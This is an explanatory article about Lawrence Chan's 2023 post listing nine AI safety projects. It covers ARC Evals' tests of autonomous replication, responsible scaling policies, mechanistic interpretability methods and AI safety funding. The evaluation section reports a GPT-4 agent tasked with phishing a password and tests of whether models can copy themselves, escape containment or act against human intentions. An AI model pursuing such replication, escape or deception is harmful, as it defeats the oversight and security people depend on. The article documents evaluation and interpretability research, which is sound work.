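# Lawrence Chan's 2023 post "What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals"

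## The post, its author and the beliefs behind the list

*What I would do if I wasn’t at ARC Evals* (2023) is a blog post by Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, describing nine projects he would consider if he were not busy at ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Chan published it on 5 September 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where many people in the field present and debate their work, and a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum is dated the next day. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Chan wrote for a fairly small community within it that overlapped heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. His projects range from reverse-engineering neural networks to chairing a grantmaking fund, so the post is also one insider's account of what that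 community was neglecting in the autumn of 2023.

### Chan's career up to the post

Chan earned degrees in computer science and economics at the University of Pennsylvania, where he worked with the psychologist Philip Tetlock on using machine learning for forecasting. He then began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, as he writes in his profile for the research training programme MATS (MATS's *Lawrence Chan*). He was based partly at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that studies how to build AI systems that serve human interests, according to his staff biography (METR's *Lawrence Chan*). Some of his early research was conceptual work on how a machine might learn human values.

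He went from Berkeley to Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory, where he worked on adversarial training and mechanistic interpretability. In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. Designers choose a neural network's architecture and training data, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody can tell why the network gives a particular answer just by reading those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the network's behaviour by working out what its small internal components compute and building up from there.

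By January 2023 Chan was at ARC Evals, and the job took him away from this kind of research. In a forum comment written as a new manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small fund that supports independent safety researchers, he said he was working full time on governance instead of technical alignment research. When he wrote the 2023 list, he had recently moved from technical to non-technical work and also had part-time experience of grantmaking.

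### ARC Evals and "lab safety standards"

ARC Evals was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Beth Barnes ran the team, and Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, the head of ARC, advised it. On its 2023 home page, ARC Evals named Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and said it was mainly testing whether their models could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of themselves. The team's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which Chan helped to write, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for these abilities.

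In broad outline, researchers tested a language model by giving it a task and running it in a loop, where a program repeatedly prompted it for its next action and let it run code, control a browser and reason in writing. If the proposed action was safe and legal, the researchers carried it out and returned the result to the model. Otherwise, they simulated a result. If the model tried to email a stranger, for example, a researcher received the email and replied in the stranger's place. The team then looked for where the model got stuck and tested whether small changes to the prompt could get it past those points.

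For the report, the team built four such agents on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave them twelve tasks, ranging from finding information in a file to fine-tuning (further training) an open-source language model. According to ARC Evals' summary, the agents completed only the easiest tasks. A GPT-4 agent told to phish a volunteer student's university password researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing login page, and then kept clicking the wrong element on a web host's site. The team did not treat these failures as the limit of what the models could do, because better software around the model might have improved the results, and the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched completed three tasks that an earlier version had failed.

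All of this dates from 2023. ARC Evals' old home page listed finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI systems would probably do at some point. The organisation, since renamed METR, has removed that item because AI systems can now do it.

Chan's own work was on what should follow from such tests. A lab safety standard is a set of precautions that a "lab", meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, accepts in advance. ARC Evals was considering voluntary standards, possibly with certification. A company whose model passed the replication threshold might have to protect it against theft, monitor it closely enough to catch unintended actions, and make sure it consistently did what its users and developers intended.

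Three weeks after Chan's post, the team set out a fuller version in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer that adopts such a policy states which dangerous capabilities its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up its systems. It also commits to tests that would give early warning, and to some way for outsiders to check that it keeps its commitments. For example, the developer regularly tests for autonomous replication. If that ability appears before the developer can reliably prevent the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it confines the model to extremely secure settings, pauses further development, or both.

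The scheme's appeal was that development would halt only if the tests found danger, so someone who expected a catastrophe and someone who thought the worry premature could both agree to it. But this made the scheme depend on the tests, and METR conceded that the science behind them was very new and might not produce measures that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. The scheme also allowed a company to continue in some scenarios if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably risky and had exhausted other remedies, provided that it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR added, in a passage it revised in October 2023 after readers complained, that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not mean them as a substitute for regulation.

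Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September, two weeks after Chan's post. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its expertise and credited the team with originating the framework that inspired the policy. Chan had decent grounds for writing that his work on standards was probably "one of the most useful things I could be doing with my life", because his team was shaping a leading AI company's commitments that same month.

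On the day Anthropic's policy took effect, ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC, and it became METR on 4 December 2023, according to METR's list of updates. It is now an independent non-profit that accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses free model access from them. Its research began with what AI agents can do, and now also covers whether they might act against human intentions and whether anyone could detect and contain them if they did.

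### The nine projects and how Chan presents them

Chan sorts the projects into three groups, with three in each:

- **Technical research:** ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which aims at an understanding of most of what the most capable models do; late-stage project management and paper writing; and the creation of concrete projects and research agendas.
- **Grantmaking:** easing the bottleneck at Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety at the time (since renamed Coefficient Giving); finding money for the other funders; and chairing the LTFF.
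- **Community building:** bringing in senior academics and research engineers; extending the mentorship available to young researchers; and writing blog posts.

Each entry follows the same template. Chan first makes the case for the project, usually by pointing to a gap and guessing at its cause. He then briefly describes how a reader could work on it, which ranges from writing a research agenda and recruiting collaborators to, for the LTFF chair, filling in a form. He finishes with "core uncertainties", the questions whose answers would most change the project's value, and leaves nearly all of them open. On paper writing, for example, he asks whether the field's poor write-ups will improve anyway as researchers get more practice, and whether time spent on write-ups would be taken from technical research. If both answers are yes, they would remove most of the case for the project.

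Chan says at the top of the post that he spent about eight hours writing and editing it, and put speed ahead of care. He had thought about each project for at least a few hours and talked to a few people he trusted, but had not looked deeply into any of them. He thought he was likely wrong about "many material facts" and made little claim to novelty. He advised readers to look into a project themselves before committing to it. The nine entries are therefore best read as informed guesses. They deserve more weight where Chan had worked on the problem himself, as with paper writing, than where he was estimating another organisation's budget or motives from outside.

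He also wrote in a personal capacity, and says in a disclaimer that he was not representing the views of ARC, the LTFF, the grant programme Lightspeed, or FAR. FAR is FAR.AI, a safety research organisation whose page *Lawrence Chan* lists him as a board member. These ties gave him inside knowledge and, on some points, a personal interest. For example, he argues that the LTFF matters and needs a good chair, and he mentions in the same entry that he is one of its guest fund managers.

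Chan offered the list to people with skills like his. Despite the title, he was not announcing a departure, and he did not write the list mainly to choose his own next job. He left it unranked and acknowledged that it was incomplete. Because it was meant for others, he said little about personal fit, which is whether a given person would be good at a given job and happy in it. He wrote that if he returned to technical research, he would first spend at least two weeks deciding what was most worth doing. Chan later said that writing the post had also helped him think through his own options, though, and he left ARC Evals about six weeks after publishing it.

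### Five beliefs

Before listing the projects, Chan states five beliefs that guided his selection. He asserts them more than he argues for them. A reader who rejects one will find part of the list much less persuasive.

Chan begins with his belief that the safety of AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), is one of the most important problems anyone can work on. All nine projects depend on this belief, and he does not try to convince readers who doubt it.

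He then says that technical research is crucial but that governance, grantmaking and community building are valuable too, and that people who do them well deserve more credit. One of the unfinished drafts he mentions was about important jobs outside technical research and how the community could stop discouraging people from taking them. Without this belief, six of the nine projects would look like second-best careers for a researcher with Chan's background.

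The belief with the most structure concerns money. Chan applies a high discount rate to current funding for AI safety, which means that he thinks a dollar spent now does considerably more good than a dollar spent some years later. He has three reasons:

1. Interest in AI safety had surged without a matching rise in funding, which put the existing funders in an unusual position. Chan expected new donors and governments to arrive, and the influence of the early funders to shrink as they did.
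2. Early efforts prepare the ground for later ones.
3. His timelines were relatively short, meaning that he expected very powerful AI fairly soon. Money that arrives after the decisive period cannot affect it.

Chan does not give a number for the rate, but a hypothetical one shows how much it can matter. Suppose a dollar loses a fifth of its usefulness with each year of delay, while a foundation earns 7 percent a year on what it keeps. After five years the dollar has grown to about $1.40, but each dollar then does only about a third as much good (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so waiting has cut the original dollar's value to about 46 cents. Waiting is better only if (1 + return) × (1 − yearly loss) is greater than 1. A patient funder could answer that the yearly loss is much smaller, because people will know more later about which work is worth funding. Chan does not address this reply when he states the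 belief, but he asks in the entry on Open Philanthropy whether the organisation was saving on purpose.

His evidence that new money was coming was thin and anecdotal. He says in a footnote that ARC Evals and FAR, both of which he belonged to, had found it "decently easy" that year to raise funds outside the usual EA sources. The forecast has held up well for METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its supporters now include the British government's AI Security Institute and general foundations such as Packard and Pew. METR's fundraising doesn't show whether a lone researcher without its reputation has found money any easier to raise.

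This view of money mainly supports the grantmaking projects. If funding loses value quickly, a foundation that gives slowly because it has too few staff to assess grants wastes some of its endowment, and a person who helps it give faster does a lot of good without donating any money.

Chan was also concerned that the community was fragile. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed many EA projects, collapsed in November 2022, and people lost grants they were counting on. Chan wanted a community that could survive such a loss, and proposed new organisations, independent grantmakers, credentials that outsiders can recognise, and outreach to a broader public. This concern leads directly to the case for funders other than Open Philanthropy. It also accounts for much of the case for a healthy LTFF and some of the case for recruiting senior academics, who bring recognised credentials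 with them.

The last belief is that people without secure career prospects, especially junior researchers, tend to choose the safe option over the one they think would matter most. Chan adds that sudden gaps in funding or mentorship push them towards jobs at existing labs and away from ambitious new research directions. He admits that he has often worried about his own job prospects and position in the community, and supposes that such worries affect less established people much more. In a footnote, he adds that, regardless of impact, it is morally wrong to persuade many people to drop out of university or change careers with explicit or implied promises of support, and then withdraw it. The mentorship project depends on this belief more than any other project does. The LTFF is also relevant, as the main source of small grants for independent researchers.

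The five beliefs support the technical projects least. Concrete research agendas would ease the career problem a little by giving newcomers something to work on, but Chan's other reasons for this group are separate from the beliefs. He enjoyed technical research, had done it with some success over the previous year and a half, and still thought it was among the best things to do for someone with the skills and with strong views about which research matters. He also thought he was most likely to take this path if he left ARC Evals, perhaps at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where managers would have had a say in what he worked on.

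## Ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the first project

Chan calls the first project on his list "ambitious", a word he later regretted, to distinguish it from narrower work on one component or one behaviour of a model. Success would help with several safety problems. If researchers could follow a model's internal computation, they could check whether it was deceiving people, find information it had but left out of its answers, and oversee its work without having to trust those answers.

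Chan thought the project had "a decent chance" of success and proposed to work on four obstacles. Researchers had no agreed language for stating an explanation, and their measures of an explanation's quality were weak. They also did not know which parts of a network to explain, and they had to choose between thorough explanations and realistic tasks.

Chan had met these problems in his own research. He helped write a paper on a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network turned each number into waves of a few particular frequencies and combined the waves to get the answer. To check this, the researchers deleted those frequencies from the network's internal activity. Its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose sharply, while deleting other frequencies did no harm. Chan then worked on a follow-up about whether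 all networks that learn such tasks learn the same solution. Networks with similar training and equal performance can have significantly different weights, so an explanation of one may not fit another. Both papers dealt with toy networks, and the researchers designed their tests for those specific cases.

### A language for explanations

An explanation such as "this component detects repeated words" is hard to test because it leaves open what else the component responds to and what the rest of the network does with the result. Chan complained that researchers specified and judged explanations in ad hoc ways. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey, makes the same complaint and adds that many studies never define the basic causal units they discuss.

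Chan mentions two attempts at something stricter. One is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) has since set out its theory at length. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and replaces the activity of one part with its activity from a run on a different input. If the match is right, the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

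The other, which Chan helped to develop, is causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, turns an explanation into a list of changes that should make no difference, and then makes as many of them as possible. Its toy example is a network that receives three numbers. According to the proposed explanation, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and component C don't matter. The test then runs as follows:

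1. The researcher draws one graph of the network's real computation and one of the explanation, and states which nodes correspond.
2. The algorithm picks a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output.
3. At each node that the explanation calls important, it picks a random input on which the explanation gives the same value. For A it could use (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It applies the same rule to whatever feeds into A, so even the second and third numbers that A receives can come from yet another input.
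4. For nodes that the explanation calls unimportant, such as C, it takes the activity from any input at all.
5. It computes the output from this patchwork, repeats the process many times, and compares the average loss with that of the untouched network.

If the explanation is accurate, the loss should barely change. Redwood chose to swap in activity from other inputs because the usual alternative, setting a component to zero or to its average, can mislead. Suppose a network usually relies on modules 1 and 2 but uses module 3 when module 2 is inactive. Setting module 2 to zero makes the network switch to module 3, so module 2 appears to do nothing. Swapping in activity from another input keeps module 2 active but with the wrong information, so performance drops.

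Redwood Research acknowledged that some wrong explanations pass the test, because the algorithm checks only whether a component treats alike the inputs that the explanation treats alike. Vague explanations also pass easily. At the extreme, someone could draw the whole network as a single box that "computes the answer". This explanation would permit no swaps inside the box, so it would pass perfectly while explaining nothing. Chan considered both causal scrubbing and causal abstraction unsatisfactory.

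### Measuring how much an explanation explains

Researchers who use causal scrubbing usually report loss recovered:

loss recovered = (random loss − explained loss) / (random loss − model loss)

The explained loss is the network's loss after scrubbing, or after replacing part of the network with the researcher's explanation of it. Redwood calculated the random loss by shuffling the correct answers so that they no longer matched the network's outputs. A score of 100% means that the explanation performs as well as the model, and a negative score means that it does worse than random.

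In January 2024 Chan gave an example of how this number can make an explanation look better than it is. In the example, the random loss is 10 nats, the explained loss is 2.6 and the model's own loss is 2.1. (A loss of L nats means that the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of about e^−L.) The score is (10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 7.4 / 7.9, or 93.7%. But the model typically gives the correct word a probability of about 12%, and the explanation only about 7%. A model 100 or 1,000 times smaller might also reach 2.6 nats. The explanation could therefore cover the grammar and common phrases that any small model learns, and miss everything that made the large model worrying.

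A sceptic makes a similar argument in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers. The sceptic roughly estimates that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than about 98% of performance does no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, so explanations of large models should recover around 99%. On Chan's figures, 99% would mean an explained loss of at most 2.18 nats. The field was far from this standard, as the best example its defender could offer was an explanation of a single component of a small model, which recovered 77%, or 30 to 40% in a more specific version.

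The defender replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, so an explanation of those things could matter a great deal even if it does poorly on average. Some of the lost performance might also come from the test, since any swap pushes a network into states it rarely visits. The reply is a good reason to distrust the average, but it doesn't help the existing explanations much, because nobody had shown that they covered the crucial things.

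In the post, Chan asked whether any measure based only on inputs and outputs could be enough. He has since named two later papers, both of which he co-wrote, as bearing on these problems. One of them, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), instead evaluates an explanation by how short a mathematical proof of the network's accuracy it allows, and how much accuracy that proof guarantees.

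They trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, and all worked in much the same way. Each paid roughly 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copied whatever it attended to. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences and requires no understanding. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases and assume the worst about anything it leaves out. The team built 102 proof strategies, of which these are representative:

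| Proof strategy in Gross and colleagues | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into its separate paths and check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of the number | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a trick for adding two uncertain terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

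Understanding the network's structure cut the work by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Among the shortest proofs, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. This gives researchers a way to grade explanations, and a vague explanation cannot easily score well because it leaves more cases to check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes general standards for the field, therefore treats the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

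The method struggled with errors that had no visible pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices at once, each simplification introduced a small error. A proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way, which would produce a total error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee became worthless. The team suspected that there is often no short, human-readable explanation for why such errors don't build up. The networks also had only one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. The proofs taught the team nothing qualitatively new about these networks.

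### Which parts to explain

A researcher who wants to explain a network from the bottom up first needs to identify its basic units. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to use as these units. Chan listed clusters of neurons and linear combinations of neurons as alternatives. A linear combination is a pattern of activity across many neurons, which one can picture as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works if only a few features are active at a time.

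Earlier theory mostly dealt with storing features in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), the other later paper that Chan named, is about computing with them. The task is to compute, for every pair of m yes-or-no features, whether both are present. The straightforward solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

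In the team's construction, pairs of features share neurons. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and becomes active only if at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that take input from both feature i and feature j shows whether both are present. If they are, all of those neurons are active. If only one is, each neuron stays inactive unless another of its input features is present, which is rare when few features are active, and averaging reduces the error further. The number of neurons therefore grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. For input features already in superposition, the abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3) neurons, while a theorem in the main text gives about the square root of m for a single layer.

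These formulas omit large logarithmic factors. In the simplest case, where features arrive separately, the proof sketch uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸. For 1,000 features, that factor is about 5 million even with natural logarithms, ten times the number of neurons in the plain solution. So the result describes how the number of neurons needed grows for very large m, and doesn't guarantee any saving at modest sizes.

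It also has a practical lesson for the choice of units, because no neuron in such a network stands for any one pair, and a researcher who labelled neurons one by one would never find the computation. Directions can also mislead. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights contains a readable direction for every pair, even though training has never given it any use for them. Finding a concept in a network's activity is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues extend this caution to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into many candidate features.

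They also showed that a deep network could do long calculations this way if it regularly cleaned up the accumulated error. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, small changes to the internal activity often leave the output almost unchanged, which they count as weak evidence of such error correction. But their theory covers only yes-or-no features and assumes that few are active at once. They concede that it might "turn out to be thoroughly confused". Networks may also solve the task differently. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy model of the same problem whose circuit is dense, whereas almost all the connections in the 2024 construction have negligible weights.

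### Thorough explanations or realistic tasks

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, explains how the model does this. The paper became the field's standard example of explaining a real language model.

They looked at the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution with its contribution to a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. Having found the heads that mattered most for the output, they looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on back through the network. They ended up with a circuit of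 26 heads in seven groups, which carries out three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others use this signal to steer attention away from "John".
3. A last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

When the team replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. The explanation that the model works by spotting repetition also correctly predicted that an extra sentence repeating "Mary" would cause errors. Such sentences raised the share of cases where the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. The team admitted that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

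Other checks went less well. Removing all the main name-copying heads reduced the model's preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The team then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the effect was equal. It was for random choices of heads, but a deliberate search found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, on a scale where the intact model scores 3.56. The analysis also left out the layers between the attention layers, and the model cannot do the task at all when most of those are removed.

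Chan reports that causal scrubbing recovers only about 50% of the loss for this circuit. The 87% figure comes from a less strict test, which leaves the 26 heads' activity intact and so mainly shows that the researchers had found the right heads. Causal scrubbing also tests their account of what the heads pass to one another, and by that standard about half of a simple behaviour in a small model remained unexplained.

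Chan wanted to improve this trade-off. The fullest explanations covered algorithmic puzzles that lack most of what makes language models interesting, and explanations of real language were incomplete. He thought researchers were putting too much effort into larger models and too little into harder tasks and more complete explanations. The indirect object task was still in use in 2026, when *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used it with the same model because the answer is a single word, the sentences are easy to vary, and there is earlier work for comparison.

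In December 2023 Chan raised a further worry, that memorised facts may have no interpretable mechanism. Addition and finding the name that appears only once both follow rules, but no rule connects an athlete's name to their sport. The shortest explanation of how a network gets from one to the other may therefore be little more than a list of the facts it has stored. Language models store many facts, and if much of their performance comes from such lists, the scores that Chan and the sceptic wanted may be impossible to reach with anything a person would call an explanation.

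### The debate since: ambitious or pragmatic

Chan left open whether the ambitious goal was possible and whether other ways of studying models were more promising. Leading groups have since given different answers. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from full reverse-engineering to what it calls "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem and judge methods by whether they help solve it.

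The main argument for this turn is that practical tasks give faster feedback. In the dialogue on the field's usefulness, the sceptic argued that a research programme needs either growing success at some useful task or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful, and doubted that mechanistic interpretability had either. A team trying to catch a model lying finds out fairly soon whether its method beats a simpler one, while a team working towards complete understanding can spend years on circuits without learning whether it is getting closer. People can also come to trust a tool because it keeps working in varied conditions, before anyone understands why it works.

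An OpenAI researcher defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on inside a model. This matters most for catching unfamiliar kinds of deception, where the pragmatic approach is weakest. Researchers can score a lie detector on lies they already know about, but a capable model might deceive in ways that nobody has thought to test. The researcher also cites work that found simpler and more faithful circuits, including recent OpenAI work on networks trained with most of their connections set to zero, so that each computation passes through only a few. This is progress on Chan's second and fourth obstacles if the findings carry over to the densely connected models that companies deploy.

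The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, was still looking for mechanistic explanations in 2026. It has long been interested in heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate of a network's behaviour and can be corrected later, whereas a proof must hold in every case. Gross and colleagues suggested moving towards such arguments to get around their main difficulty, which was that a proof has to allow for the worst combination of small errors. In a heuristic argument, researchers can assume that these errors mostly cancel until someone finds a reason why they don't, but the result is no longer guaranteed. Safety researchers worry about models that behave well on typical inputs and badly on rare ones, so they would need evidence that heuristic arguments can detect the rare cases too.

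## The other eight projects: funding, people and writing

In 2023, most of the money for research like this came from Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Chan estimated that it spent $100–150 million a year on "longtermist" causes, which aim to protect the long-term future, chiefly from dangerous AI and pandemics. He guessed that around $50 million of this went to technical AI safety. Both figures seemed small to him compared with assets of roughly $10 billion.

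Chan's guess for technical safety was too high. Ajeya Cotra, who ran this part of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, put the figure at about $25 million for 2022 and a similar amount for 2023 up to October (*New roles on my team*, 2023). Cotra thought it could easily double with more staff. The lower figure strengthens Chan's complaint.

The other funders were much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave perhaps $20 million a year and the LTFF $5–10 million. Manifund, a new platform where individual "regrantors" choose the grants, had about $1.9 million. Chan thought these funders were short of money, while Open Philanthropy was short of people to assess grants.

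### Why Open Philanthropy gave slowly

Cotra was the only person evaluating technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy when Chan wrote, which limited how many proposals it could investigate each year, however large its endowment. Chan thought the most important remedy was to go and work there. Someone could also help Open Philanthropy design programmes that handle many grants without much loss of quality, or start a research project able to absorb a lot of money. He warned that just writing a request for proposals would achieve little, because somebody still has to judge the replies.

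Open Philanthropy's staff largely agreed with him. Its first technical grantmakers had left by the end of 2021. Cotra took over in late 2022 and first spent months on emergency grants after FTX collapsed. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, staff added that few technical people wanted to assess research instead of doing it. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking, had put off hiring because his priorities kept changing and he feared new jobs might soon disappear. He now thought this was a mistake, because his team was constantly turning down opportunities for lack of time.

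Chan had asked whether Open Philanthropy was saving on purpose. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), partly answered that question eighteen months later in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. He reported about $50 million in commitments to technical safety research in 2024 and called that pace too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring senior people, including a failed search for someone to lead the work, and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Open Philanthropy had also been slow to see that more capable AI models were making such research more productive. Chan was therefore right about the shortage of staff, but a grantmaker who joined in 2023 would also have had to persuade colleagues that the grants were worth making.

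A rival explanation is that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund some groups at all. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and ruled out others, such as research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern. Moskovitz explained that each grant took attention and worry as well as money, and that he wanted to save these for causes he believed in. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager whose own organisation had lost Open Philanthropy funding, thought the exclusions went much further. He argued that people who were controversial or did right-of-centre policy work had little chance of a grant, and that many of the field's founders could no longer get money for the work they considered most important.

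Habryka had a stake in the matter and had inferred some of this from private conversations. But Open Philanthropy announced in October 2025 that Good Ventures would now consider digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, so at least some of the restrictions were real. Having more grantmakers would not have removed them. The restrictions don't explain much about 2023, though, because by Habryka's own account Open Philanthropy had directly or indirectly funded almost everyone on his list in 2022.

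The argument about staffing returned in 2026, after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. With one fewer hire, this money usually sat in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving (2026), advertising the same round of jobs, gave a lower average of at least $10 million a year across all its catastrophic risk teams.

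The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He could name five established organisations that could make good use of another $10 million. The SFF already hires people for a month or two to look into such groups and then directs millions of dollars based on their advice. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the SFF should stop if it doesn't.

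Muehlhauser replied that an organisation with a funding gap might be looking for other donors, have received a grant recently, or be waiting for someone to have time to review it. It might also do some good with more money, but not enough good to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. He expected most of the new staff time to go on finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications. Coefficient Giving had closed an open call for proposals to make time for this, which supports Chan's warning about such calls.

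How short-staffed a funder is therefore depends on how it wants to give. A funder that gave more money to well-known groups after a quick check could spend far more per employee than one that investigates each grant closely or helps create the organisation it funds. Chan was unsure whether to favour broad or careful grantmaking, and Alexander and Muehlhauser still disagreed about it.

### The smaller funders and the LTFF's missing chair

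Chan thought it unhealthy for one foundation to pay for nearly all the field's research, even if it gave generously. A reader with a high income could donate, or raise money for the LTFF, Manifund or a new fund. Others could try to persuade a foundation that already funded related work, such as Schmidt Futures, to give more. He did not know whether this would be easier than speeding up Open Philanthropy, or whether growing interest in AI would solve the problem anyway. He also wondered how useful a funder would be if it did not share the community's main beliefs.

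The LTFF needed a new chair because it was separating from Open Philanthropy. According to Caleb Parikh's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), Open Philanthropy paid all the operating costs of EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, and employed the LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal. Her supervisor at Open Philanthropy sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the fund's parent charity. After FTX's collapse, both sides wanted a more clearly independent grantmaker. Bergal would therefore step down, and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million over six months.

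Parikh expected $120,000 a month in donations, or $360,000 with the match, and thought the LTFF could spend $1 million a month well. The monthly gap of $640,000 was the "serious funding crunch" in Chan's post, but it soon eased. On 13 September 2023, eight days after Chan's post, Linch and calebp (2023) added to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. But two-thirds of the total came from Open Philanthropy, so the fund was not yet financially independent.

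The LTFF had other problems besides money. In *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, Linch, calebp and abergal (2023) wanted someone who could help it distribute $5–15 million a year. Half of applicants waited more than 28 days for a reply, and the fund managers disagreed about how much to concentrate on AI and how far to antagonise the big AI companies. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that most managers worked only 3 to 10 hours a week on it, and that EA Funds had one full-time employee.

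The LTFF seems never to have filled the post, and it closed in 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total according to EA Funds, or about $43,000 each. Parikh announced the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, writing that other funders now ran large programmes and that the managers had more valuable things to do. Many of the grants he found most exciting had also created legal or reputational risks for the parent charity. Chan had foreseen this problem, writing that being inside Effective Ventures might limit the fund's ambitions.

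He had also predicted that the LTFF's failure would be very bad for the field. The damage was probably smaller in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, because independent researchers had more places to apply. EA Funds was starting a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff and about $1 million, and Habryka had set up Lightcone Commons, which planned to distribute $15–25 million in its first round.

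### The new money

The influx of money Chan predicted has arrived, though much of it came from the early funders. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The technical safety team alone made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. That is at least six times Cotra's figure for 2022.

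*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough estimates for the whole field and counts Coefficient Giving's work slightly differently. The newer names it lists include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic; and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Funder | Chan's estimate, 2023 | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
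|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $100–150M a year, all longtermist causes | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | none given | $60M | $350M |
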